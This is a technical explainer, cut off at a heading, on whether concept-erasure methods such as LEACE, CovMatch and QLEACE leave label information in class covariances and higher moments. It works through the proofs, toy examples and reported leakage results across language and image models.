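# Testing whether concept erasure leaves information in covariance and higher moments

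## What does linear guardedness guarantee, and what does it leave open?

Concept erasure methods edit a neural network's internal representations to remove one chosen piece of information. A representation is the vector of numbers that the network computes for an input at some layer. Its length, the dimension d, ranged from 768 to 5,376 in the language and image models that Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) used in *MANCE*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, uses "concept" broadly to mean a reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts. In erasure, a concept is more narrowly an attribute with a label for every input. A common test case is the gender of the person in a short biography. The label, Z, is either 0 or 1 in most work.

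Each of the two values of Z has a class-conditional distribution, which is the distribution of representations in d-dimensional space among inputs with that value. The representation carries information about the concept exactly when the two distributions differ. Researchers usually look for a difference with a probe, a classifier trained to predict Z from the representation alone. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, and a nonlinear probe is typically a small neural network. An eraser is a map r that replaces each representation x with an edited vector r(x) to try to make probes of r(x) fail.

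One reason to erase a concept is fairness. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the example of an organisation that wants gender to have no effect on the decisions of its résumé-screening system. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied a similar case. They gave large language models hiring tasks with realistic details, such as company names and instructions to be highly selective, and found that interview rates differed by up to 12% between racial or gender groups. Moving the models' representations to a neutral midpoint along the race and gender directions cut the differences to under 1% in most cases.

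The other reason to erase a concept is to learn what a network uses. A probe may find information that doesn't affect the network's output, so Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing a property and checking whether the network's behaviour changes. In BERT, an early Google language model, they found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the model's predictions depended on it. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, includes a recent version of this method, which measures a concept's effect as the difference between a model's predictions before and after erasure.

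Both uses depend on how complete the erasure is. In the first, the screening system can still use a candidate's gender if the nonlinear layers after the edit can recover it. In the second, the concept must be fully removed before unchanged behaviour can show that the network doesn't use it.

### Guardedness and the equal-means theorem

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) formally define successful erasure in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*. They start from mutual information, which is zero only when the representation and label are statistically independent, and weaken it by restricting which predictors are considered. A representation guards a concept against a family of predictors if the best predictor in the family, given the representation, achieves no lower loss than the best guess that ignores the representation.

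*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) extended the definition to whole classes of loss functions. Under this definition, X guards Z if, for every loss in the class, no other random vector would leave the best predictor in the family with a higher expected loss. An equivalent and more practical condition is that no predictor in the family beats the trivially attainable loss, which is the lowest expected loss of any predictor that returns the same output for every input. *Linear guardedness* is the case where the predictors are linear and the losses are all those that are convex in the prediction, meaning that the loss at the average of two predictions never exceeds the average of the two losses. Cross-entropy, squared error and the hinge loss of support-vector machines all qualify.

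Their main theorem reduces this to something that anyone can check with two averages. A representation linearly guards a concept if and only if every class has the same mean:

E[X | Z = 0] = E[X | Z = 1].

Two other conditions are each equivalent to linear guardedness: every coordinate of X has zero covariance with Z, and every linear predictor has the same average output in each class.

The proof that equal means suffice takes one application of Jensen's inequality, which holds that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. Take any linear predictor η and any convex loss L. Within each class, replace the predictor's varying outputs with their average:

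E[ L(η(X), Z) ] ≥ E[ L( E[η(X) | Z], Z ) ].

Because η is linear, its average output within a class equals its output at the class mean. If the class means coincide, that output is the same for both classes, so the right-hand side is the loss of a constant predictor. Every linear predictor therefore has at least as high a loss as some constant predictor.

For the converse, suppose that a constant is the best linear predictor under cross-entropy. Then the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight is zero at that constant. For two classes, the best constant predicts Z = 1 with probability p, the share of class 1, and the derivative there is E[(p − Z)X], which is minus the covariance of X and Z. That covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the class means, so the derivative is zero only if the means are equal. If they differ, moving the weights a small step along the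 difference lowers the loss.

### The LEACE formula

Equal means alone are easy to arrange, since sending every representation to zero does it. Belrose and colleagues looked for the affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that equalises the means while moving the representations as little as possible in mean squared distance. The answer is LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure:

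r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ).

Here μ is the mean of all representations, and the factors act from right to left. Subtracting μ centres the data. The whitening matrix W is the inverse square root of the covariance matrix Σ (a pseudoinverse if Σ is singular). It gives the data variance 1 in every direction and removes correlations between coordinates. P then projects onto the directions in which the whitened data covary with the label. With two classes there is only one such direction, the whitened difference between the class means. W⁺ undoes the whitening, and LEACE subtracts the result from x.

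Whitening keeps the edit small when coordinates are correlated. In an example adapted from the LEACE paper, the first coordinate and the label are independent coin flips worth ±1, and the second coordinate is their sum. The class means differ only in the second coordinate. A plain orthogonal projection would set that coordinate to zero, a mean squared change of 2. LEACE uses the correlation between the coordinates to subtract only the label's contribution, which leaves a copy of the first coordinate and reduces the mean squared change to 1. When the data are already centred and white, whitening has no effect, and *MidSteer* (2026), a study of methods for steering generative models, proves that LEACE then reduces to the common practice of deleting a single direction.

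On BERT's representations of short biographies, LEACE brought logistic-regression probes for gender down to chance. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between its true-positive rates for men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

Requiring the eraser to be affine restricts its form but doesn't affect the strength of the guarantee. A follow-up post from EleutherAI, where LEACE's lead author worked, derives the smallest edit among all functions of the representation, including nonlinear ones. This edit satisfies the same condition of zero covariance with the label, so it protects against the same predictors. It also requires estimating the probability of each label given the representation, which is hard in high dimensions.

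### What linear classifiers can still find

The theorem applies to convex losses, and accuracy is not a convex loss. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of a predictor that always assigns the correct label a probability just above one half. Its accuracy is perfect, although its cross-entropy is almost that of a coin flip. Accuracy can also be high when the class means are exactly equal. Suppose that a single coordinate x is always 0 in class 0, while in class 1 it is 1 in 99% of cases and −99 in the rest. Both means are 0, so x linearly guards the label, but predicting class 1 whenever x is above 0.5 is right 99.5% of the time if the classes are equally common. Training with a convex loss will not find this rule, because a linear score that rises with x would incur a very large loss on the few points at −99. The guarantee covers predictors trained this way, but not thresholds chosen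 directly for accuracy. It also does not cover classifiers with more than two output classes, whose predictions can leak a concept that the representation linearly guards.

The guarantee also doesn't automatically extend to new data or to subgroups. LEACE estimates the class means from a sample and makes them exactly equal only on that sample. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a logistic probe fitted to the same sample will perform at chance by construction, so its failure doesn't show that a probe would fail on new data.

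Their treatment of subgroups goes further. Suppose a hospital shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can diagnose a collapsed lung, and wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube. Patients with a collapsed lung have tubes more often. Assume that within each diagnosis the tube and no-tube groups have equal means, m₁ for the collapsed lungs and m₀ for the others. Then the overall difference between the tube and no-tube means is

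(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀),

where π₁ and π₀ are the shares of collapsed lungs among patients with and without a tube. Because π₁ and π₀ differ, the expression is zero only if m₁ = m₀, and then no linear model can learn the diagnosis. An eraser that equalises the overall means and keeps the diagnosis linearly readable must therefore leave a difference between tube and no-tube patients who share a diagnosis. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports leakage of this kind for gender in biographies once the probe works within one class of the task.

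### From means to higher moments

All of this concerns linear readers. For nonlinear ones, the two-class form of LEACE shows at once how much the eraser leaves alone. Write δ for the difference between the class means. The formula then simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁺(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁺δ].

Because the fraction is a single number, LEACE moves each representation only along δ. In a 768-dimensional space, this leaves the 767 coordinates perpendicular to δ unchanged. The classes already had equal means on these coordinates, but any differences in their variances or correlations remain after the edit.

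The covariance gap, ΔΣ = Σ₁ − Σ₀, measures this second kind of difference, where Σ₁ and Σ₀ are the covariance matrices of the two classes. Avitan and colleagues added a separate step to their eraser to reduce the gap, because LEACE is not designed to do so.

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) shows which predictors can exploit class differences in covariance and higher moments. A moment of order k is the average of a product of k coordinates, repeats allowed. Order 1 gives the mean, and orders 1 and 2 together give the covariance. A polynomial predictor of degree N is a constant plus a weighted sum of such products, each with at most N factors. Under conditions on the loss, the paper's two theorems together show that no polynomial predictor of degree N beats the best constant predictor if and only if all class-conditional moments up to order N are equal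 across classes. The equal-means theorem is the case N = 1. For N = 2, the classes must have equal means and equal covariance matrices, and QLEACE, a second eraser from the same paper, is designed to make them equal.

The same proof works for polynomial predictors because a polynomial in x is a linear function of products of x's coordinates. By Jensen's inequality, replacing the predictor's outputs with their average within each class does not increase the expected loss. That average depends on the class only through its moments up to order N. If those moments are equal across classes, the average is the same constant for every class, so that constant does at least as well as the polynomial.

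This half of the theorem needs only a convex loss and moments that exist. The other half requires a loss with bounded derivatives. In addition, the loss's derivative with respect to the score for one class, taken on examples of the other classes, must never be zero and must not depend on which of those classes the example belongs to. Cross-entropy meets these conditions because this derivative is the probability that the predictor assigns to the wrong class, which is strictly between 0 and 1. Hinge loss does not meet them. When one class is much more common than the other, a support-vector machine can settle on a constant prediction even though the means differ, so its failure proves less than the failure of a fully optimised logistic probe.

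### Two classes that differ only in spread

The simplest example of the problem has one coordinate. It is normally distributed with mean 0 in both classes, but its variance is 1 in class 0 and 4 in class 1. The two classes are equally common. Because the means are equal, the coordinate linearly guards the label. Its covariance with the label is zero, so LEACE has nothing to remove and returns every value unchanged.

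A logistic probe fitted to this distribution assigns probability one half to every input and stays at 50% accuracy. The covariance gap, however, is 3, so by the theorem of Quirke and Belrose some quadratic predictor must do better. Dividing one density by the other and taking logarithms gives the best one:

log[ p₁(x) / p₀(x) ] = (3/8)x² − log 2.

The log-odds of class 1 are positive when |x| exceeds √((8/3) log 2), or about 1.36. The probability of class 1 is one third at x = 0 and 94% at x = 3. Predicting class 1 when |x| > 1.36 classifies 83% of class 0 and 50% of class 1 correctly, or about 66% overall. Predicting class 1 only when x > 1.36 is a linear rule, and it reaches 58%. This is another case where a guarantee about convex losses does not extend to accuracy.

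| Rule | One coordinate | Ten independent coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted logistic probe | 50% | 50% |
| Best linear threshold | 58% | 58% |
| Best rule of any kind | 66% | 93% |

With ten independent coordinates of this kind, the best rule predicts class 1 when the sum of their squares exceeds 18.5. This sum averages 10 in class 0 and 40 in class 1, and the rule is right about 93% of the time. The extra coordinates don't improve linear rules, because any weighted sum of the coordinates is still normally distributed with mean zero in both classes and has four times the variance in class 1.

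Much weaker differences add up in the same way. If the variances differ by only 10%, a classifier using one coordinate reaches 51% accuracy, which few experiments would distinguish from chance, but one using 768 independent coordinates reaches about 82%. Coordinates of real representations are correlated, so this figure is an idealisation, but it shows why a covariance gap that looks negligible in each entry may still let a classifier predict the concept.

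### The distance to full independence

The strongest goal is to make the representation independent of the concept, so that the two class-conditional distributions are identical and no classifier can beat guessing. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* uses "perfect" only for this case, which it defines as zero mutual information between the edited representation and the label. Linear guardedness is the first step towards independence because it makes the class means equal, and each further step does the same for the next order of moments.

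Matching the classes' moments up to a fixed order does not, in general, make the classes indistinguishable. Suppose a coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability in class 0 and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in class 1. The first three moments agree, but the fourth is 1 in class 0 and 3 in class 1. No polynomial predictor of degree three or lower improves on a constant under a convex loss, yet checking whether |x| is exactly 1 separates the classes without error. If representations stay within a bounded region, distributions whose moments match at every order must be identical. Without that bound, different distributions can share all their moments, as the log-normal does with some distributions that look quite different from it.

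Higher-order moments also take more computation because their number grows quickly with order. At d = 768, a covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, and there are about 76 million distinct third-order moments.

Belrose and colleagues doubted that anyone could remove all information about a concept without destroying the representations, unless they knew in detail how the data were generated. They noted that, in the worst case, a representation could hold the concept in encrypted form. The two class-conditional distributions would then differ and all the information would be present, but under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no practical probe could extract it.

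## How much of an erased concept survives, and how much of it lies in the covariance?

Avitan and colleagues measured what survives LEACE in 13 language models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. From each model's middle-layer representations, they erased one of three concepts: the gender of the person in a short biography, the safety of a chatbot's response, or sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They drew 12,000 examples for each of the 39 model-concept pairs. They fitted the eraser on 7,200, used 2,400 to decide when to stop training the probe, and tested on the remaining 2,400.

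The probe was a small neural network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with 128 hidden units, trained from scratch on the edited representations for up to 200 steps. Leakage is the probe's test accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the more common class, in percentage points. A second probe measured damage to a control concept, such as profession when the erased concept was gender.

After LEACE, leakage averaged 18.6 points, and the probe was at chance in only 5 of the 39 settings. In Mistral-7B, the probe identified sycophancy with 92% accuracy, compared with 55% for guessing.

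This leakage probably doesn't come from differences between the class means. The probe was trained on the same 7,200 examples from which LEACE had already removed those differences, so it had no linear signal to learn. The means can still differ on new data. He and colleagues show that the squared difference, in whitened coordinates, scales with d/n, where n is the number of fitting examples. That ratio runs from 0.12 to 0.75 across the 13 models, so the class means probably did differ in the test examples. Someone with other labelled examples could learn this difference, and might recover more than Avitan and colleagues measured.

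### CovMatch, step by step

To find out whether the covariance gap ΔΣ carried the remaining signal, Avitan and colleagues added a projection called CovMatch after LEACE. It has five steps:

1. Compute ΔΣ from the fitting examples.
2. Find the eigenvectors of ΔΣ. For an eigenvector e of length 1 with eigenvalue λ, eᵀΔΣe = λ, so λ is the difference between the two classes' variances along e.
3. Keep the two eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value.
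4. Add the direction of any mean difference that LEACE has left, and make the three directions perpendicular unit vectors. They form the columns of a matrix D.
5. Replace every representation x with x − DDᵀx, which sets its components along the three directions to zero.

LEACE leaves almost no mean difference on the fitting data, so only the two eigenvectors matter for the concept. Once fitted, the map is the same for every input and doesn't require the input's concept label.

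With CovMatch, mean leakage fell from 18.6 to 8.9 points, but the three concepts behaved very differently.

| Concept | Leakage after LEACE | After LEACE and CovMatch | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 13.3 points | 0.3 points | 98% |
| Gender | 20.4 points | 14.8 points | 27% |
| Safety | 22.2 points | 11.5 points | 48% |
| Mean | 18.6 points | 8.9 points | 52% |

The safety results also differed widely between models, which the average does not show. Leakage fell from 24.9 points to zero in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 17.6 to zero in Gemma-3-27B, but only from 31.5 to 30.0 in Mistral-7B and from 32.7 to 31.0 in Llama-3.2-3B. The gender results were more uniform. Well over half of the leakage remained in most models, including 27.6 of 31.2 points in Mistral-7B.

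### Why 52% is not the covariance's share

The roughly even split in the table doesn't show that half of the leakage lies in the covariance and half in higher moments, because CovMatch leaves part of the covariance gap in place and also removes other information.

It removes less because deleting two directions does not make the covariance matrices equal. Written in terms of its eigenvectors, the gap is

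ΔΣ = λ₁e₁e₁ᵀ + λ₂e₂e₂ᵀ + λ₃e₃e₃ᵀ + … + λ_d e_d e_dᵀ.

CovMatch deletes the first two terms and leaves the others unchanged. In the smallest model, where d is 896, up to 894 differences in variance remain. In the earlier example of ten independent coordinates, all of the information is in the covariance, and the best classifier reaches 93% accuracy. The eigenvalues of the gap all equal 3, so CovMatch deletes an arbitrary two of the ten directions, and the best classifier still reaches 91%. A drop as small as the one for gender can therefore occur even when all of the leakage is second-order.

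The choice of directions adds to the problem because CovMatch ranks them by the absolute difference in variance, while how well a direction separates the classes depends on the ratio. A direction with variances of 1,000 and 1,050 has an eigenvalue of 50, so it ranks above one with variances of 1 and 4, whose eigenvalue is 3. For normal distributions, the lower-ranked direction carries more than a thousand times as much information per example, measured by relative entropy.

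Avitan and colleagues argue that the eigenvectors after the second describe noise, and that deleting more of them removes no further leakage and starts to harm the control concepts. The table they cite reports only the version that deletes two directions. If the result holds, it shows that no single further direction helps much, but many small differences in variance could still add up.

CovMatch also removes more than the covariance gap, because it deletes everything in the two directions. In the earlier example, a coordinate is always +1 or −1 in one class and normally distributed in the other. If the normal variance is raised from 1 to 1.1, the classes remain perfectly separable, but the variance gap alone would allow only about 51% accuracy, so nearly all of the information is in the shape of the distributions. CovMatch would still select this coordinate for its variance gap and delete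 it, and leakage would fall from 50 points to zero.

The control concepts give direct evidence of such side effects. On average, LEACE left the accuracy of profession probes unchanged, while adding CovMatch lowered it by 1.6 points. In Gemma-3-12B, adding CovMatch lowered it by 8.7 points. The deleted directions evidently held information about profession as well as gender.

For sycophancy, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which ignores covariance, did about as well in the models that leaked most. INLP repeatedly fits a linear classifier and deletes the direction the classifier uses. It left 0.3 points in Mistral-7B and in both Llama models, where LEACE left between 30 and 37. The INLP figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Avitan and colleagues used test results to choose the best step of each run. Even so, they suggest that sycophancy occupies a few directions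 in these models and that deleting those directions is enough, whichever statistic is used to choose them.

### Limits of the probe and of the averages

Some of the zeros may be due to a weak probe. For gender in Gemma-3-12B, measured leakage was zero after LEACE and 6.7 points after LEACE and CovMatch. CovMatch applies the same projection to every input, so it cannot add information about the label. The LEACE-edited representations must therefore have contained at least as much information, which the probe did not detect. The difference is too large to be sampling error, since the standard error of one accuracy on 2,400 examples is about 1 point. The probe's 200 training steps were probably too few because one or two directions with very large variance dominated the input.

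The same thing could have happened in other settings. After CovMatch, 16 of the 39 settings were at chance, 12 of them for sycophancy. In nearly all of these, the accuracy equalled the share of the majority class to three decimal places. A probe gets exactly this accuracy if it gives every input the same answer, which it may do because there is nothing to find or because training stalled.

Avitan and colleagues set limits on how far accuracy for the control concept may fall, and average a method's leakage only over the settings where it stays within the limit. The number of settings that qualify matters less here than elsewhere in the study. With a 1-point limit, LEACE qualifies in 38 settings and LEACE with CovMatch in 30, so their average leakage figures of 18.3 and 9.6 describe different sets of models and concepts. With a 10-point limit, both qualify in all 39 settings, and the averages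 are the 18.6 and 8.9 given above.

Coverage has a much larger effect on comparisons with the study's full method, MANCE++, which adds an iterative stage after CovMatch. In each of 60 rounds, this stage computes the direction in which a nonlinear probe's prediction changes fastest. It keeps only the part of that direction along which nearby unedited representations also vary, and moves each representation slightly to reduce its component along that part. Mean leakage fell to 1.6 points over the 33 settings within the 1-point limit and to 0.0 over the 37 within the 3-point limit. A version that didn't restrict the direction in this way left 5.7 to 10 points. These figures are also biased towards zero because the best round was chosen by its test results.

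### The same two steps on images

On images, CovMatch reduced leakage only slightly compared with LEACE. Avitan and colleagues erased 40 attributes of celebrity photographs, one at a time, from the 768-dimensional representations of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. Mean leakage was 6.4 points after LEACE and 5.1 after CovMatch.

The average is low because the probe did no better than always guessing the majority class for 16 of the attributes, such as baldness, even when only LEACE had been applied. Where the probe did better than that, the covariance step usually changed little. Leakage went from 37.3 to 37.7 points for "male", from 40.0 to 38.0 for "wearing lipstick", and from 30.3 to 26.7 for "smiling". There were only 300 test images per attribute, so the standard error is up to 3 points, and none of the three changes is clearly distinguishable from zero. With 1,200 fitting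 examples for 768 dimensions, CovMatch may also have chosen its two directions partly from noise.

### Matching covariances without deleting directions

A cleaner test reshapes one class, without deleting anything, so that its full covariance matrix equals the other's. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) ran this test on biographies in *Representation Surgery*. They edited only the representations that a classifier with 96.8% accuracy labelled as male, moving them towards the female ones. One edit matched only the means, and the other matched both the means and the full covariance matrices.

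They then trained a logistic regression to predict each person's profession and compared its true-positive rates for men and women across 28 professions. Matching the covariances as well as the means, instead of the means alone, reduced the typical gap from 0.141 to 0.093 for BERT, from 0.094 to 0.070 for GPT-2, and from 0.139 to 0.085 for Llama 2. Accuracy in predicting professions dropped by 1.0 to 1.4 points. LEACE gave gaps close to those from matching the means alone.

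Covariance can affect the profession classifier's true-positive rates even though the classifier is linear. A true-positive rate is the share of a profession's members who score above a threshold, which depends on the spread of the scores as well as their average. Two groups with the same average score can therefore have different true-positive rates.

Matching covariances also changed which representations lie close together. Singh and colleagues found that, after the edit, about 52% of each biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender, which is what chance predicts for a dataset that is 52% male. They also prove that the edit makes the average squared distance between two people of the same gender equal to the average between a man and a woman. This holds for any distribution because average squared distance depends only on the means and total variances. For the same reason, the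 result does not rule out differences in higher moments.

### Erasing whole classes

An experiment on image classes, faces and 3D shapes separates the covariance from higher moments more clearly. Cai, Kim and Joo (2026), in *Forgotten but Recognizable*, consider a service that must forget certain classes, such as a person who has asked for deletion, but still releases its network's representations. A recipient with labelled examples could train a new classifier on those representations and recognise the deleted person again. Retraining the network without the deleted classes barely helps. A linear probe recovered 80.1% of the inputs from those classes before retraining and 78.4% after.

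Cai and colleagues tested erasers on seven pairs of network and dataset, with three different numbers of erased classes for each pair, giving 21 settings. "Recovery" is the share of test inputs from the erased classes that a new probe assigns to the correct class. They also trained detectors, which were MLPs with two hidden layers, only to tell erased-class inputs from all others. They scored the detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random erased-class input above a random other input (50% at chance).

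| Edit | Recovery, linear probe | Recovery, MLP | Detector AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 82.7% | 96.5% |
| LEACE | 22.8% | 71.0% | 94.7% |
| QLEACE | 0.1% | 9.3% | 83.2% |
| One normal distribution for all remaining classes | 0.1% | 9.1% | 83.4% |
| ERASE-M | 0.04% | 0.1% | 54.1% |

The linear probe's 22.8% after LEACE does not violate linear guardedness. LEACE can treat classes in two ways, and both allow such a figure.

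LEACE can erase a two-valued label that records whether an example's class is erased or remaining. This makes the mean of the erased classes equal to the mean of the remaining ones, but the individual classes keep different means. A linear probe with one output per class can use those differences even when only one class is erased. Suppose three classes cluster around −1, 0 and 1 on a line, and the middle one is to be erased. Its mean already equals the combined mean of the other two, so LEACE changes nothing. A linear probe with scores −4x, 1 and 4x for the three classes picks the middle class whenever |x| is below 1/4, and identifies that class almost perfectly.

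Alternatively, LEACE can erase the full class label, which makes all the class means equal. The best linear probe then gives the same score to all equally common classes. The probe predicts the class with the highest score, so differences too small to noticeably affect the loss determine its prediction.

### Recovery and detection

QLEACE, which also equalises covariances, cut the MLP's recovery from 71.0% to 9.3%, but the detector's AUC fell only from 94.7% to 83.2%. A theorem by Cai and colleagues helps to explain why the two can diverge. It covers edits that disguise each input from an erased class c as a member of some remaining class k. Let Q be the distribution of the disguised inputs, P that of the real members of class k, and π the share of class c that receives this disguise. If all classes are equally common and the service's own classifier accepts the disguise, even the best possible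 probe recognises at most a fraction

KL(Q ‖ P) / (π − 1 − log π)

of the disguised inputs. KL is the relative entropy, which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With 99 remaining classes and disguises assigned evenly, π is 1/99 and the denominator is about 3.6, so a relative entropy of 0.36 limits recovery to 10%.

The bound gets tighter as π shrinks because real members of class k outnumber the disguised inputs from class c by 99 to 1, so the most accurate probe answers k unless the evidence for c is strong. AUC doesn't depend on how common each group is, so this protection doesn't apply to a detector measured by AUC. The corresponding bound on AUC doesn't involve π, and it guarantees chance performance only if Q and P are identical.

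For normal distributions, the relative entropy is the sum of a term for location and a term for shape:

½(μ_Q − μ_P)ᵀΣ_P⁻¹(μ_Q − μ_P) + ½[tr(Σ_P⁻¹Σ_Q) − d − log det(Σ_P⁻¹Σ_Q)].

Matching the means removes only the first term. Cai and colleagues measured the effect of the second term by testing two versions of their method, ERASE-M, which moves each erased input to the mean of a randomly chosen remaining class. When each input kept the shape of its original class, a linear detector reached an AUC of 54.6%. A detector with a Gaussian kernel, which compares inputs by their distance, reached 58.4%, and MLPs with one and two hidden layers reached 71.8% and 73.8%. When ERASE-M also gave the inputs the shape of their new class, the MLP with two hidden layers fell to 54.1%, and a linear detector would have shown almost none of this difference.

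With earlier methods for erasing classes, how much is recovered similarly depends on the probe. One of them, R-ESC, moves erased inputs towards the means of the remaining classes without changing their shape. An MLP recovered more of the erased classes from R-ESC's output than a linear probe did, and the two-layer detector reached 89.1%.

### Evidence for moments beyond the covariance

QLEACE applies a different map to each class, and Quirke and Belrose warn that this can add label information that the original representations did not contain. The detector's 83.2% after QLEACE therefore does not by itself prove that information remains in third or higher moments.

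The row for one normal distribution is better evidence. Cai and colleagues moved all erased inputs to a single normal distribution fitted to the remaining classes together, so the moved inputs had roughly the same mean and covariance as those classes combined. The detector still reached 83.4%, probably because the remaining classes form dozens of separate clusters while the moved inputs also fill the space between them, a difference that means and covariances don't capture.

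ERASE-M avoids the problem by imitating one remaining class at a time. For classes with enough examples, it models the target as a mixture of several normal distributions, which captures more than a mean and a covariance. Replacing each mixture with a single normal distribution made the edited inputs easier to detect, so structure beyond the covariance matters even within one class. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, gradient-boosted trees and detectors built on higher moments all performed close to chance on inputs edited with the full version.

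### Estimating the covariance's share

The fraction of leakage that disappears when an eraser acts on the covariance as well as the means varies widely with the measure.

| Measure | Means only | Means and covariance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe leakage, Avitan and colleagues | 18.6 points | 8.9 points | 52% |
| MLP recovery of erased classes, Cai and colleagues | 71.0% | 9.3% | 87% |
| Detector AUC above chance, Cai and colleagues | 44.7 points | 33.2 points | 26% |
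| True-positive gap for BERT, Singh and colleagues | 0.141 | 0.093 | 34% |

These percentages are not fixed properties of the representations. Different moments can carry the same information, so accuracy does not divide neatly between them. If the covariance and the third moments each identify the concept, removing either one alone may leave leakage almost unchanged, and its share will then appear close to zero. The 52% also comes from deleting two directions, while the other comparisons use edits meant to fully match the covariances.

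A quadratic probe trained after LEACE would give a more direct estimate. By the theorem of Quirke and Belrose, it can beat a constant prediction only if there is a covariance gap, and any additional accuracy from an MLP would indicate how much information lies beyond the covariance. But a quadratic probe needs a lot of data. Even the smallest model in the study by Avitan and colleagues has about 400,000 distinct products of two coordinates, and a probe with that many weights can fit 7,200 training examples perfectly without learning anything about the concept.

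## Does making the covariances equal remove the rest?

QLEACE gives every class the same mean and covariance matrix, so by the polynomial moment theorem no quadratic predictor can achieve a lower convex loss than a constant guess. Yet some of the neural networks that Quirke and Belrose trained on QLEACE-edited data predicted the class better than they did from unedited data.

### How QLEACE picks a target and moves each class to it

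Many combinations of mean and covariance could serve as the common target. QLEACE uses the one that the classes can reach with the least expected squared movement. Suppose class i makes up a share λᵢ of the data and has mean mᵢ and covariance Σᵢ, and the target has mean m and covariance S. The derivation first finds the way to move each class to a given target with the least expected squared movement, and then finds the target that minimizes the total across classes.

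If x′ is the edited version of x, the expected squared movement within class i is

E‖x − x′‖² = ‖mᵢ − m‖² + tr Σᵢ + tr S − 2 tr Cov(x, x′).

Once the target is fixed, only the last term can vary. The best edit therefore keeps x′ as strongly correlated with x as the target covariance allows. The map that achieves this is affine:

Tᵢ(x) = m + Aᵢ(x − mᵢ), where Aᵢ = Σᵢ^(−1/2) (Σᵢ^(1/2) S Σᵢ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σᵢ^(−1/2).

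Multiplying out gives AᵢΣᵢAᵢ = S, so the edited class has the required covariance. If the classes are normally distributed, Tᵢ is the optimal transport map, meaning the one that turns one distribution into the other with the least movement. Even if the classes aren't normal, a lower bound from transport theory shows that no other map, linear or nonlinear, gives a class the target mean and covariance with less movement.

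The best target mean is the overall mean of the data. The best target covariance is the solution of

S = Σᵢ λᵢ (S^(1/2) Σᵢ S^(1/2))^(1/2).

Together they define the Gaussian Wasserstein barycentre. If we replace each class with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance, the barycentre is the normal distribution with the smallest average squared transport distance to these replacements. S appears on both sides of the equation, so Quirke and Belrose solve it by iteration. The formula for Aᵢ requires every Σᵢ to have full rank, which takes more than d examples per class.

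In one dimension, the target standard deviation is the weighted average of the classes' standard deviations. In the earlier example of two normal classes with variances 1 and 4, the standard deviations are 1 and 2, so the target is 1.5. QLEACE multiplies class 0 by 1.5 and class 1 by 0.75. Both classes then follow the same normal distribution, and no classifier can tell them apart.

The same example shows why QLEACE requires the label of every point it edits. A value of 1 becomes 1.5 if it comes from class 0 and 0.75 if it comes from class 1, and the value alone does not determine which map applies. LEACE uses labels only for fitting, then applies the same map to every input.

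This problem had already come up in fairness research. In *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*, Xu and Strohmer (2022) used affine transport towards a barycentre to make data less informative about a sensitive attribute such as race. They objected to existing barycentre methods, which correct a model's outputs, because they require knowing each new person's sensitive attribute, which can leak.

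### Why class-specific maps can add information

The data processing inequality implies that an eraser applying the same map to every input cannot increase the information about the label. The inequality does not apply to an eraser that uses the label to choose the map, because the output can contain information about which map was chosen, and therefore about the label.

For example, suppose two equally common classes take only the values ±1 and ±2. In class A, ±1 have a total probability of 0.9 and ±2 have a total of 0.1, and these probabilities are reversed in class B. The best classifier predicts A for ±1 and B for ±2, and is right 90% of the time.

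Classes A and B both have mean zero, and their variances are 1.3 and 3.7, so their standard deviations are 1.14 and 1.92. QLEACE multiplies class A by 1.34 and class B by 0.80 to give both the average standard deviation, 1.53.

| Original value | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 | ±1.34 (90% of the class) | ±0.80 (10%) |
| ±2 | ±2.69 (10%) | ±1.59 (90%) |

The means and variances now agree, but the two classes no longer share any value, so a classifier can reach 100% accuracy, which was impossible with the original values. The fourth moments still differ, at 8.1 for class A and 5.8 for class B.

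A threshold on x² classifies as accurately after the edit as before it. Predicting B when |x| is above 1.47 is right for 90% of each class. A quadratic probe trained with cross-entropy would not find this rule, because the guarantee covers convex losses such as cross-entropy. The rule can still be accurate because the guarantee doesn't cover accuracy.

Equalising the means alone can have the same effect if the eraser uses labels. EleutherAI published such a method, Oracle LEACE, before QLEACE. With two equally common classes, it moves every member of each class by half the difference between the class means, towards the other class's mean. If the original values are whole numbers and class 0's mean is 0.4 lower than class 1's, class 0's values end up 0.2 above whole numbers and class 1's end up 0.2 below them, so every edited value identifies its class.

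This can also happen with real data that isn't discrete. Quirke and Belrose point out that pixel values have a fixed range, so all images lie inside a box with one dimension for each colour channel of each pixel. QLEACE stretches and skews this box differently for each class, and a flexible enough network could learn to tell which of the resulting shapes an image lies in.

### Training networks on edited images

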